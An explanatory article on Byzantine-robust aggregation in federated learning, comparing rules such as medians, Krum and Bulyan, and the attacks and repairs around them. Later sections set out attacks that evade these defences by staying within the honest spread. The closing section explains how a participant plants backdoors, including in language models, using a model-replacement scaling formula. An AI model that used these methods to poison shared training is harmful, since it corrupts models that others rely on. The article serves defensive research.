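Several aggregation rules can stop Byzantine participants from moving the combined update far, provided that most participants are honest and send fairly similar updates. These rules include medians, trimmed means and methods that ignore updates far from the rest. Plain averaging fails against even a single attacker. However, the robust rules discard some honest information in every round, even if nobody attacks, and can shut out honest participants with unusual data.

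### Why averaging fails

Suppose five honest participants send 0.4, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5 for one parameter, which add up to 5.2. A sixth participant who wants the mean to be −3 sends 6 × (−3) − 5.2 = −23.2, which makes the mean of all six values −3. The same calculation works for any target, and the attacker can repeat it for every parameter.

Giving participants different weights doesn't help. Blanchard and colleagues proved that one Byzantine participant with a nonzero weight can dictate the result of any weighted sum. If the server halves the attacker's weight, the attacker can double the value it sends. The attacker needs to know the honest updates to hit an exact target, but it can ruin the mean without knowing them by sending a huge value.

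Now suppose there are the same five honest participants and two attackers who each send −10. The honest mean is 1.04, but the mean of all seven values is −2.11, which has the wrong sign, so the gradient step would move the parameter in the wrong direction.

### Medians and trimmed means

In order, the seven values are −10, −10, 0.4, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5, and the median is the middle one, 1.0. If both attackers sent +10 instead, the median would be 1.2. No values they send can move it below 1.0 or above 1.2. As long as fewer than half of the participants are Byzantine (n > 2f), the median always lies between the lowest and highest honest values.

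A real update has an entry for every parameter. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each entry separately. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops each entry's largest and smallest values and averages the rest. To cope with two attackers, the server drops two values from each end. In the example, this removes both false values and the honest values 1.2 and 1.5. The remaining values are 0.4, 1.0 and 1.1, and their mean is 0.83.

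With a trimmed mean, unlike the median, the server must decide in advance how many values to drop. If the server expected one attacker and dropped one value from each end, one −10 would remain and the result would be −1.26.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, where each update is treated as a point in space. For a single parameter, this is the ordinary median, so it is 1.0 in the example. With more parameters, the geometric median can differ from the coordinate-wise median. If three participants send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), because two out of three send zero for each parameter. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the mean. The geometric median has no general formula, so the server has to approximate it step by step.

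### Krum and Multi-Krum

The server could instead select one of the updates it received, such as the one with the smallest total squared distance to the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding attackers can defeat this rule. In the example, one attacker sends −100 and the other sends −15.8, the mean of the other six values. The mean of all seven values is then also −15.8. The server selects −15.8 because the value closest to the mean always has the smallest total squared distance.

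Krum guards against Byzantine participants by ignoring distant updates. Given n participants, of which up to f are attackers, it scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then selects the update with the lowest score. With seven participants and two attackers, each score uses three neighbours.

| Value | Nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.49 |
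| 1.0 | 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 | 0.30 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 | 0.18 |
| 1.2 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.5 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.50 |
| −10 (each attacker) | −10, 0.4, 1.0 | 229.16 |

Krum selects 1.2. The two attackers are close to each other, but each attacker's score also counts its distances to two honest values, which are far away. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, which ensures that every attacker's score includes distances to at least two honest updates.

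Krum uses only one update, whereas Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores. In the example, Multi-Krum returns 1.1 if m is 3. If m is 5, it selects the five honest values and returns their mean, 1.04. If the attackers had sent less conspicuous values, some of those might have been among the five.

### Bulyan

Krum compares whole updates, so it can miss one that is abnormal in a single parameter. If honest updates differ at random by about 0.01 in each of a million parameters, the squared distance between two of them is about 1,000,000 × 0.01² = 100. If an attacker sends the honest mean with 7 added to one parameter, the squared distance from this false update to each honest update is about 99. The false update is closer to the honest ones than they are to each other, so Krum may well select it, although one parameter is off by 700 times the usual difference.

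El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault introduced Bulyan in 2018 to address this weakness. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) describes Bulyan as a combination of Krum and a form of trimmed mean, which catches an extreme value in any single entry. In the version described in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), the server first uses Krum to select n − 2f − 2 candidate updates. For each parameter, it then averages the n − 4f − 2 candidate values closest to the candidates' median.

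Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so it needs 11 participants to cope with two attackers. The seven in the example would be enough for only one.

### Conditions and computing costs

The rules differ in how much computation they require from the server. The complexities below describe how that computation grows with the number of participants n and the number of parameters d. Most come from *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023).

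| Rule | Condition | Result in the example | Cost grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | No attackers | −2.11 | dn |
| Coordinate-wise median | n > 2f | 1.0 | dn |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | n > 2f | 0.83 | dn log n |
| Geometric median, with precision ε | n > 2f | 1.0 | dn + d/ε² |
| Krum | n > 2f + 2 | 1.2 | dn² |
| Multi-Krum, m = 5 | n > 2f | 1.04 | dn² |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | Too few participants | At least dn² |

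With 100 participants, Krum takes very roughly 100 times as many operations as the coordinate-wise median, because it calculates the distance between every pair of updates. Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly, but the server can calculate these distances once and reuse them.

A more thorough rule would examine every group of n − f updates and average the group whose members are closest together. In the example, it would return 1.04. But with 100 participants and 10 attackers, it would have to compare about 17 trillion groups.

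### A general definition of robustness

Surviving one crude attack on one parameter proves little, so theorists look for guarantees that cover every possible attack. The method must also let the model learn. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a server that always returned zero would be immune to attackers, but its model would learn nothing.

Allouah and colleagues therefore measure how close a rule comes to the honest mean. They call a rule (f, κ)-robust if

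(distance from the rule's result to the honest mean)² ≤ κ × spread

The spread is the mean squared distance of the honest updates from their own mean, and κ is a constant called the robustness coefficient. The inequality must hold for every set of updates and every choice of which n − f participants are honest.

In the example, the spread of the honest values is 0.13. The squared error is 0.01 times the spread for the median, 0.20 times for Krum and 0.33 times for the trimmed mean. For the plain mean it is 76 times the spread, and the attackers could increase it without limit by sending larger values, so no κ is large enough. Even when a rule meets the definition, attacks that stay within the honest spread are still possible.

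No rule can reduce κ to zero if there may be attackers. Suppose that five participants send 0 and two send 1. If the five who sent 0 are honest, their spread is zero, so the rule must return 0. But the honest participants may instead be the two who sent 1 and three of those who sent 0. The honest mean is then 0.4 and the spread is 0.24, so the rule's squared error is 0.16, or two-thirds of the spread. In general, κ can't be lower than f/(n − 2f).

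For 10 attackers among 100 participants, this minimum is 0.125. Ignoring constant factors, Allouah and colleagues' upper bounds on κ are about 0.14 for the trimmed mean, 1.1 for Krum and 1.3 for both kinds of median. As the share of attackers approaches zero, so does the bound for the trimmed mean, while the others stay near 1.

The coefficient κ also limits how well training can work. Allouah and colleagues showed that, if participants compute gradients on all their data, the squared length of the honest gradient falls to at most 4κG² plus a term inversely proportional to the number of rounds. G² bounds how much the honest participants' gradients differ. If they all have the same data, G is zero and training can get as close as desired to a point where the loss is flat. If their data differs, attackers may be able to keep training from reaching such a point, and running more rounds won't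 remove the error.

### The 2026 analysis of Multi-Krum

According to Bareilles and colleagues, practitioners have long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum, but nobody had proved it robust in this sense before 2026. In 2017, Blanchard and colleagues sketched a guarantee for a slower version, which repeatedly runs Krum and sets the selected update aside. They left open whether taking the m updates with the lowest scores in a single pass would also work.

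Bareilles and colleagues proved that it does, and they also improved how rules are compared. A rule that is robust with κ = 6 is also robust with κ = 10, so a published κ may be higher than necessary, and the rule with the lower published value isn't necessarily better. Each rule has a single optimal coefficient, κ*, which is the smallest κ for which the guarantee holds. They define it as the highest ratio of squared error to spread that any set of updates can produce.

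Calculating κ* exactly is difficult. Bareilles and colleagues found upper limits by proof and lower limits by constructing unfavourable cases. For 100 participants, 10 of them Byzantine, their formulas give these limits:

| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.20 | 6.56 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 90 | 0.50 | 2.62 |

Both limits are lower for Multi-Krum than for Krum, but the ranges overlap, so they don't prove that Multi-Krum's coefficient is smaller. In this case, Multi-Krum's upper limit starts to fall only when the server averages at least 39 updates. With fewer, the proof gives no better guarantee than for Krum. The experiments that Bareilles and colleagues cite do favour Multi-Krum.

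The guarantees are also rather weak in absolute terms. If the server knew which participants were honest and used the update from one of them at random, its squared error would on average equal the spread. Multi-Krum's worst-case limit is more than two and a half times that, though ordinary results should be much better.

The new proofs require only n > 2f for both Krum and Multi-Krum. They use a score that counts one more neighbour. With this score, Krum selects 1.0 instead of 1.2 in the example, while Multi-Krum with m = 5 still returns 1.04.

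### The breakdown point

The minimum value of κ, f/(n − 2f), grows without limit as the share of attackers approaches one half. At one half or above, no rule can work, because the server can't tell which of two equal groups is honest. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) proves that this remains true however much data each participant provides.

The guarantee can fail well before one half if honest participants disagree. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, cite a theorem that puts the limit at

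f/n ≤ 1/(2 + B²)

Here B² measures the part of the honest participants' disagreement that grows with the square of their mean gradient. The limit is one half if B² is 0, one third if B² is 1, and one quarter if B² is 2.

The example of five zeros and two ones shows why disagreement lowers the limit. If the participants who sent 1 are honest, the honest values have a mean of 0.4 and a spread of 0.24, which is 1.5 times the square of the mean. With B² = 1.5, the limit is 2/7, equal to the share of attackers. The rule has to return 0, so the parameter doesn't move, even though the honest participants would on average benefit from moving it.

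This makes the real breakdown point hard to know in advance, because a server can't measure how much the honest participants disagree without knowing which ones are honest.

### The best achievable error

Yin and colleagues asked how accurate any method can be when a share α of the participants is Byzantine. Suppose that there are n participants with k training examples each. For problems whose loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum, no method can guarantee an error smaller than roughly

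α/√k + 1/√(nk)

The first term is the effect of the attackers, and the second is the ordinary sampling error from having only nk examples. The attackers have an effect because an honest update typically deviates from the true gradient by an amount proportional to 1/√k, so false updates that deviate by a similar amount can go undetected.

If 100 participants have 10,000 examples each and 10% of the participants are Byzantine, the sampling error and the attackers' effect are both 0.001, leaving out constants. With 10,000 participants and the same share of attackers, the sampling error falls to 0.0001, but the attackers' effect stays at 0.001. Adding participants therefore reduces the attackers' effect only if it lowers their share, though giving each participant more data also reduces it.

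Yin and colleagues proved that the trimmed mean achieves the best possible error, up to constant and logarithmic factors, if extreme gradients are rare and the server doesn't trim far more than necessary. The median works under milder conditions but adds an error of about 1/k, where k is the number of examples each participant holds, because the median of skewed data differs from its mean. This extra error matters when participants have little data. If 10,000 phones hold 25 examples each and 10% of the phones are Byzantine, the two unavoidable error terms are 0.02 and 0.002, but the median's extra term is 0.04.

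These figures don't account for the number of parameters, d, which can make the error much larger. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the error of the coordinate-wise rules can be √d times the best possible under weaker assumptions about the gradients. For a model with a million parameters, that factor is 1,000. The limits on κ don't grow with d, but only because they compare the error with the total spread over all parameters, which itself tends to grow with d.

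Yin and colleagues also tested both rules on handwritten digits, with 40 machines training a simple classifier. Two of the machines (5%) had reversed labels, so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on. Averaging reached 88.0% accuracy without the reversed labels and 76.8% with them. Under the same attack, the median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%. Averaging lost 11.2 percentage points even though the false updates had moderate values.

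### The price when nobody attacks

The mean of 100 honest updates contains about a tenth as much random noise as a single update. Krum returns a single update, so with 100 participants its result is roughly ten times as noisy as the mean. The median is only about 25% noisier than the mean for values that follow a bell curve, which is like losing a little over a third of the data. Multi-Krum, which averages m selected updates, can keep most of the benefit of averaging if m is large.

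A noisier result slows training, because the server has to take smaller steps or wait for participants to process more examples. Krum's original guarantee applies only while the true gradient is larger than the noise in one participant's update multiplied by a factor that depends on the numbers of participants and attackers. For seven participants and two attackers, the factor is 7.3. The gradient shrinks as training approaches a good solution, so the guarantee eventually stops applying unless participants reduce the noise. Halving the noise takes four times as many examples.

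The loss of accuracy may be small if the participants have similar data. Yin and colleagues found that the median's accuracy under attack was only 0.8 percentage points below that of averaging without an attack, and this gap includes whatever harm the attackers still did. But they divided the images among the machines at random, which is unrealistic for federated learning.

Participants with unusual data can lose much more. Suppose seven honest people train a keyboard model together, and two of them write in a language the others don't use. For a parameter that matters only to this language, those two send an update of 1 and the other five send 0. The mean is 0.29, so averaging would gradually teach the model the language. The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, Krum and Multi-Krum with m = 5 all return 0, so the parameter never changes.

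A third speaker of the language would raise the trimmed mean to 0.33, but the median would stay at 0 until there were four speakers. Assuming one attacker instead of two would raise the original group's trimmed mean to 0.2 but leave the server with no protection against a second attacker. From the updates alone, the server can't distinguish two honest people with unusual data from two attackers who agree on a false value.

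## How do attackers get past robust aggregation, and what repairs exist?

Attackers get past robust aggregation by sending false updates that resemble honest ones and push the model in the same direction every round. Honest updates differ from one another, so a rule that ignores outliers won't exclude a false update that falls within their spread. Averaging each participant's updates over time narrows this spread, as does mixing participants' updates before combining them, so attackers can do less damage. But when honest participants hold different kinds of data, no method that relies only on the updates can remove all of the error attackers cause.

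### Inside the honest spread

An attacker can hide a steady bias within the random variation among honest updates. A participant usually computes its update from a random sample of examples, so even honest participants with the same kind of data send different values. These differences largely cancel out over many rounds, but a steady bias accumulates. Suppose that honest values for one parameter vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 1. Over 100 rounds, one honest participant's deviations typically add up to about 10 in either direction, while those of an attacker who always sends the mean minus 1 add up to −100. The attacker's value doesn't stand out in any single round, since about a third of honest values are at least as far from the mean.

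Medians, trimmed means, Krum and Bulyan process each round separately, so they can't detect a pattern across rounds. Bulyan was designed to catch a false update that gets past Krum by changing one parameter a lot, but an attacker can instead change every parameter a little. If honest updates deviate from the mean by about σ, independently, in each of d parameters, the squared distance between two of them is about 2dσ². If a false update shifts every parameter from the mean by zσ, its squared distance from each honest update is about (1 + z²)dσ², which is smaller for any z below 1. Colluding attackers can also send identical updates, which gives each of them several neighbours at distance zero.

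### The largest safe shift

*A Little Is Enough*, by Moran Baruch, Gilad Baruch and Yoav Goldberg, describes the best-known attack of this kind. The attackers compute honest updates on their own data and use them to estimate the mean and standard deviation of each parameter. They don't need to see anyone else's updates if their own data is representative. Then they all send the mean plus z standard deviations.

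To choose z, the attackers work out how to control the median. They need some honest participants whose values happen to lie even further out than the false one. With n participants, of whom f are Byzantine, the number they need is

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

where the brackets mean rounding down. Together, the f attackers and these s honest participants form a majority, so the median can't be lower than the false value. The largest safe shift is then the largest z for which

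Φ(z) < (n − s)/n

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above the mean. If 24 of 50 participants are Byzantine, they need two honest participants to reach a majority of 26. The right-hand side is then 48/50 = 0.96, which gives z = 1.75.

This value is probably too high. It comes from counting the two honest participants as a share of all 50, although they must come from the 26 honest ones. A peer review of the conference version of *A Little Is Enough* gives the share as (n − f − s)/(n − f). In the example, this is 24/26, or 0.923, and z falls to 1.43. If honest values follow a bell curve, at least two of the 26 lie beyond 1.43 standard deviations about 60% of the time, but beyond 1.75 only about 28%.

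### Results in 2019

The researchers tested the attack with 51 participants on two small image classifiers. One recognised handwritten digits and had about 80,000 parameters. The other had about a million parameters and sorted CIFAR10's small photographs into ten categories, with 59.6% accuracy when nobody attacked. In the main CIFAR10 test, 20% of the participants were Byzantine and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. The accuracies below are calculated from the percentage losses reported in *A Little Is Enough*.

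| Aggregation rule | Share of accuracy lost | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

Krum did worst because it selected the false update, so the model received the whole shift. When the researchers shifted every participant's parameters by the same amount, accuracy fell to a similar level, 20.9%. Even when only 5% of participants were Byzantine, Krum's accuracy fell by a third.

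The plain mean did best because it diluted the false values. If a fifth of the participants shift their values by one standard deviation, the mean moves by only a fifth of a standard deviation. A server still can't rely on averaging, because a single attacker can ruin the mean with a huge value. An attacker who controls several participants can have one send a huge value and use the others for the subtle attack, in case the server uses a robust rule.

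The tests used larger shifts than the formula allows. In the digit experiments, which had 12 attackers among 51 participants, the formula gives a z of 0.6, but the attackers used 1.5. The attack still worked, so attackers can do damage without controlling the median.

The attack did more damage on harder tasks. When every participant shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, the digit classifier reached 77.8% accuracy, while the photograph classifier fell to 17.5%. The researchers explain that participants agree more closely on an easy task, so the standard deviation is smaller.

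Peer reviewers of *A Little Is Enough* criticised its small models and datasets. One also pointed out that the attack works where the assumptions of the theorems behind the defences fail, so it doesn't contradict those theorems. They assume that honest updates vary little compared with the gradient itself, but in ordinary training the updates may vary too much.

### Reversing the direction

A gradient step improves the model only if the combined update has a positive inner product with the true gradient, meaning that the two point in roughly the same direction. Xie and colleagues (2020) designed inner-product manipulation to make this product negative. The attackers estimate the mean of the honest updates and send a negative multiple of it.

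For example, suppose the honest gradient values for a parameter have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the attackers send −0.05, that value is only 0.3 standard deviations from the mean but has the wrong sign. A server that selects it moves the parameter in the wrong direction. The attack gets easier as training progresses, because the true gradient shrinks while the noise from random sampling remains. To reverse the update under plain averaging, attackers who make up 20% of the participants have to send more than four times the honest mean, with the sign reversed.

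### Attacks fitted to the defence

Fang and colleagues (2020) treated the choice of false updates as an optimisation problem. Their attacker works out which way each parameter would move without an attack, then looks for the false values that push it furthest the other way under the server's aggregation rule. For example, the five honest values 0.4, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5 have a mean of 1.04. Two attackers who each send 0.39 reduce the trimmed mean to 0.83, because the server drops 1.2 and 1.5 along with the false values. Sending −10 would have had the same effect but been far more conspicuous. Against Krum, the attacker starts with a large reversed step and shrinks it until Krum would select it.

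Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) showed how to attack without knowing the aggregation rule. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum. In both, the attackers all send an honest-looking update plus γ times a chosen direction, and make γ as large as a distance limit allows. Min-Max keeps the false update's distance from every honest update within the largest distance between any two honest updates. Min-Sum limits the total distance to all honest updates, which usually forces a smaller shift. According to Xiao and colleagues, Min-Sum often harms distance-based rules more because its updates are harder to tell from honest ones.

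### Averaging each participant over time

If attackers hide in random noise, the server can leave them less room by reducing the noise. Karimireddy and colleagues (2021) proposed doing this with momentum, a running average that developers already used to speed up training. Each participant keeps its own average and sends that instead of its latest gradient:

new average = (1 − α) × old average + α × latest gradient

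With α = 0.1, the noise in the average settles at about 23% of the noise in a single gradient. An attacker who wants to stay within one standard deviation of the honest mean can therefore push less than a quarter as far per round. To get the same noise reduction by having participants process more examples, the server would have to ask for 19 times as many.

Momentum averages each participant's gradients across rounds, so it needs participants that return regularly, unlike a phone that joins one round and then disappears. Gaucher and colleagues point out that when participants send noisy gradients, no method can reach the best possible error unless the server can recognise the same participant from one round to the next.

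Selecting a few participants at random creates another problem, since attackers may by chance form a majority. If 20 of 100 participants are Byzantine and the server picks ten each round, at least half of those ten are Byzantine in about one round in 40. No aggregation rule works in such a round. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026) proves that a server can still be robust if it clips the changes in participants' gradients from round to round, which limits how far a bad round can move the estimate.

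### Centred clipping

In the same 2021 paper, Karimireddy and colleagues proposed an aggregation rule that also uses the previous round's result. The server computes each update's difference from that result, shortens any difference longer than τ to length τ, and then averages all the differences.

Suppose the centre is 1.0, τ is 0.5 and the server receives the five honest values above and −10 from each of two attackers. After clipping, the differences from the centre are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Their mean is −0.1, so the result is 0.9. Neither attacker could have moved the result by more than 0.5/7, or about 0.07, whatever they sent. Unlike Krum or a trimmed mean, the rule lets every honest participant contribute to the result.

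τ is hard to choose. A small value slows honest learning, and a large one gives attackers more influence. The theory sets τ according to the spread among honest participants, which the server can't observe. Gaucher and colleagues propose a related rule with a general guarantee. Its robustness coefficient κ limits the squared error relative to the honest spread. If fewer than a quarter of the participants are Byzantine, κ is at most about three times the theoretical minimum.

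### Bucketing

Momentum and clipping don't solve the problem of participants having different data. A participant with unusual data deviates from the rest in the same way every round, so averaging its updates over time doesn't bring them closer to the others. Attackers can exploit this without sending abnormal values. In the mimic attack, they all copy one honest participant, and a rule that favours the largest cluster then gives that participant's data far too much influence.

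Karimireddy and colleagues (2022) proposed bucketing to make honest updates more alike. The server shuffles the updates, groups them into small buckets, averages each bucket and applies a robust rule to the averages. Suppose the shared keyboard model has eight users, two of whom write in the rare language and send 1 while the others send 0. The median of the eight updates is 0. With buckets of two, the two speakers land in different buckets six times out of seven. The bucket averages are then 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and their median is 0.25, the same as the mean of all eight updates.

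Bucketing weakens protection, because one attacker can spoil a whole bucket. If the two speakers were attackers who each sent 1,000, the median would usually be 250. Buckets of two roughly halve the share of attackers an aggregation rule can withstand.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues (2023) proposed a method that doesn't weaken the protection in this way. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, counting the update itself, and then applies a robust rule.

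When two attackers send −10 alongside the five honest values, the five values closest to each honest value are the honest ones. Mixing therefore replaces each honest value with the honest mean, 1.04, and each attacker's value with −3.5, the average of −10, −10, 0.4, 1.0 and 1.1. The median of the seven new values is 1.04, compared with 1.0 without mixing. Krum and the trimmed mean also return 1.04 after mixing.

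Less obvious attacks still leave some error, and the server has to calculate the distance between every pair of updates, as Krum does. Mixing also doesn't always give a minority influence. If seven people train the keyboard model and the server expects up to two attackers, two speakers of the rare language still don't affect the median. With three speakers, mixing changes each of their updates from 1 to 0.6 and each of the other four from 0 to 0.2, so the median rises from 0 to 0.2. The mean without mixing would be 0.43.

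### The error that differing data leaves

Because the server can't tell unusual honest updates from false ones, some error remains at the end of training, whatever the aggregation rule.

Suppose 100 hospitals train a model with a single parameter x. Each hospital's loss is ½(x − a)², where a is the best value for its own patients. Ninety hospitals send updates that fit a = 0, and ten send updates that fit a = 1. If those ten are attackers, the right answer is x = 0. But they may be honest children's hospitals, while ten of the other ninety are attackers sending the same updates as the honest hospitals. The right answer is then the average of a over the 90 honest hospitals, which is 10/90, or about 0.11.

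The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it must give the same answer. The best compromise is halfway between the two correct answers, which is off by 0.056 in each case. Momentum doesn't help because there is no noise to average out. Bucketing and mixing don't help either, since they only rearrange the same information.

Gaucher and colleagues cite a general theorem on this limit. For any training method, there are problems on which the squared length of the gradient at the end is at least

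(G²/4) × f/(n − (2 + B²)f)

B² is again the part of the honest participants' disagreement that grows with the square of their mean gradient. G² is the part that remains at the best solution. In the hospital example, B² is 0 and G² is 0.099 if the children's hospitals are honest. The formula then gives 0.0031, which is the square of 0.056, so the example reaches the limit exactly.

### Training with inexact gradients

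Gaucher and colleagues also show that a robust server's situation is mathematically the same as that of somebody who trains alone with slightly wrong gradients. If an aggregation rule has robustness coefficient κ, the gradient it returns satisfies

(error)² ≤ κG² + κB² × (length of the true gradient)²

Mathematicians have long studied optimisation with errors of this form, and their results now apply to Byzantine training without separate proofs. With a bowl-shaped loss and a small enough share of attackers, ordinary gradient descent with a good aggregation rule gets as close to the lowest loss as the theorem permits, up to a constant factor.

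The same approach also gives faster methods, with a speedup that depends on the condition number, the ratio of the loss function's largest curvature to its smallest. Gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to the condition number, while the accelerated method that Gaucher and colleagues propose needs a number proportional to its square root. For a condition number of 100, these quantities are 100 and 10. Fewer rounds mean less communication, which is often the main bottleneck.

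The new method is faster than gradient descent but more sensitive to attackers. In the worst case, ignoring constant factors, gradient descent tolerates one attacker in 100 at this condition number, and the new method tolerates one in 1,000. The best comparable earlier methods tolerated one in 10,000. These guarantees apply to bowl-shaped losses, which neural networks don't have.

### Learned weights and trusted data

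In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025), the server learns how much weight to give each participant. The server takes a provisional step, sends the resulting model to the participants, and collects their losses and gradients on it. It raises a participant's weight if that participant's earlier gradient agrees with the combined gradient on the provisional model, and lowers the weight if the reported loss is high. A limit on the number of nonzero weights forces the server to exclude some participants, and a cap on each weight stops any of the rest from dominating.

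In one test on handwritten digits, 40% of the participants sent reversed gradients, and the server quickly learned to give them almost no weight. Each update takes two rounds of communication instead of one, although Parsa and colleagues report that training needs fewer updates. Participants also report their own losses, so an attacker can claim a low one. An honest participant with difficult data may have a high loss and lose influence.

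The server can get around the hospital problem if it has information that doesn't come from the participants. Xiao and colleagues give it a small, vetted dataset, from which it computes a trusted reference direction. The server then moves each update towards this reference by a fraction λ = c(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. If c is 0.5, an update at right angles to the reference moves halfway towards it, and one pointing the opposite way takes on the reference direction completely.

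With trusted data, the method no longer needs the usual limit on the share of attackers. Xiao and colleagues report better results than the geometric median on three image datasets, including when many participants were Byzantine. But someone has to collect and check the trusted data, and participants often use federated learning because they can't share theirs. If the trusted data contains no children, the server will also skew the updates from the children's hospitals towards the wrong answer.

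### Tests with Muon in 2026

Muon is a recent optimiser (a method for turning gradients into parameter changes) that has worked well for large language models. It treats each layer's update as a matrix and rescales it to be equally strong in all its independent directions. The server also fixes the length of the step, so attackers can affect only its direction.

In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) combined Muon with momentum, buckets of two and the geometric median. They simulated 25 participants, five of them Byzantine, with very different shares of the CIFAR10 photographs. The two models were ResNet-18 (11 million parameters) and ViT-Tiny (5 million). The table shows some of the results, in percent.

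| Set-up | Attack | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Muon | Adaptive | 88.0 | 74.0 |
| ViT-Tiny, Muon | Strongly reversed updates | 66.5 | 31.7 |
| ViT-Tiny, AdamW | Strongly reversed updates | 64.7 | 21.5 |
| ResNet-18, plain mean | Best of four candidates | 88.7 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-18, geometric median | Best of four candidates | 88.1 | 36.5 |

AdamW, the standard optimiser for many large models, lost more accuracy than Muon under the same attack, although its participants didn't use momentum, which may explain part of the gap. In the last two rows, the attackers tested four false updates on the current geometric median before choosing one. Accuracy under plain averaging fell to that of random guessing, while the geometric median kept some accuracy even though the attackers had designed their updates to defeat it. Under milder attacks, averaging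 did at least as well as the geometric median in all twelve comparisons.

Average accuracy understates the damage. The adaptive attack reduced ResNet-18's average accuracy by 14 points, but accuracy on the worst category fell from 72.4% to 25.1%.

Much of Muon's advantage over simpler methods comes from faster learning rather than resistance to attack. Starting from the same trained model, Malinovsky and colleagues compared Muon with a simpler way of rescaling updates. After 200 more rounds with strongly reversed updates, Muon reached 85.0% and the simpler method 82.4%.

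Momentum also helped less than the theory might suggest. Under the adaptive attack, the usual α of 0.1 gave 74.0%, hardly better than the 73.4% without averaging over time. Less averaging (α = 0.3) gave 82.7%, while more averaging (α = 0.03) gave only 51.0%. A long average follows the true gradient slowly, and the harm from this lag can outweigh the benefit of less noise.

When eight of the 25 participants used inner-product manipulation, Muon reached 90.1% if the participants had similar data but only 69.1% if their data differed strongly. The buckets may have contributed to the damage, because eight attackers can spoil eight of the 13, a majority.

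### Distance from current models

Malinovsky and colleagues also trained a language model with seven honest participants and two Byzantine ones. They measured its perplexity per byte of text, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. With Muon, perplexity rose from 1.875 without an attack to 1.938 under the most harmful attack tested. With AdamW, it rose from 2.268 to 2.358.

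This model had 38 million parameters and was trained on short, simple stories. The smallest model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 in January 2025 is about 40 times larger, and R1 is about 18,000 times larger. Results from small models may not hold for larger ones, because the worst-case error of some robust rules grows with the number of parameters. Experiments with nine or 25 simulated participants also provide little evidence about a system with thousands of real ones, many of which take part only occasionally. Malinovsky and colleagues describe their experiments as "mechanism checks on simulated workers" and don't claim that the method would be secure in real use.

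## Can a participant plant a hidden behaviour?

A participant in shared training can plant a backdoor, and a single attacker can do it in one round if updates are combined by plain averaging. Limiting the size of updates and adding noise stops simple attacks, but backdoors that respond only to rare inputs have got past both defences in tests. Some backdoors have stayed in a model for hundreds of rounds after the attacker left. Researchers have also planted backdoors in language models during federated fine-tuning, usually with attackers making up a much larger share of the participants.

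### Normal accuracy, hidden errors

Unlike sabotage, a backdoor hardly changes a model's overall accuracy, so ordinary tests miss it. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made an image classifier label green cars as birds. Only 30 of the 60,000 photographs in CIFAR10 show green cars, so mislabelling all of them would lower overall accuracy by 0.05 percentage points.

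Earlier backdoors responded to a pattern of pixels that the attacker had to add to each picture. The green-car backdoor works on unaltered photographs that other people take. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also planted backdoors in a model that suggests the next word. One made the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", and some others made it complete sentences with brand names.

The simplest method is to train on mislabelled examples and submit the resulting update like anyone else. This works poorly under averaging, because the honest updates dilute the attacker's and soon erase its effect.

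### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues solved the dilution problem by scaling up the attacker's update. In their version of federated learning, the server picks m of the n participants each round and computes

new G = G + (η/n) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₘ)

G is the shared model, η is the server's step size, and each u is the difference between a participant's model and G. The attacker has trained a model X that does the normal task well but contains the backdoor. To make the new G equal X, the attacker solves the equation for its own update:

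u = (n/η) × (X − G) − (sum of the other updates)

When training has nearly converged, the other updates mostly cancel. The attacker can then ignore the last term and send (n/η) × (X − G). The server multiplies this by η/n, which undoes the scaling.

Suppose there are 100 participants, η is 1, and one parameter is 5.0 in G and 5.2 in X. The attacker sends 100 × 0.2 = 20. If the other updates add up to 0.3, the new value is 5 + 20.3/100 = 5.203, very close to the attacker's target. Without scaling, it would have been 5.005. Early in training, the other updates might add up to 30, and the new value would be 5.5, far from the target.

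An attacker who doesn't know n or η can raise the scaling factor each round until the backdoor works. The attack still has a good chance of success if the factor is somewhat too small.

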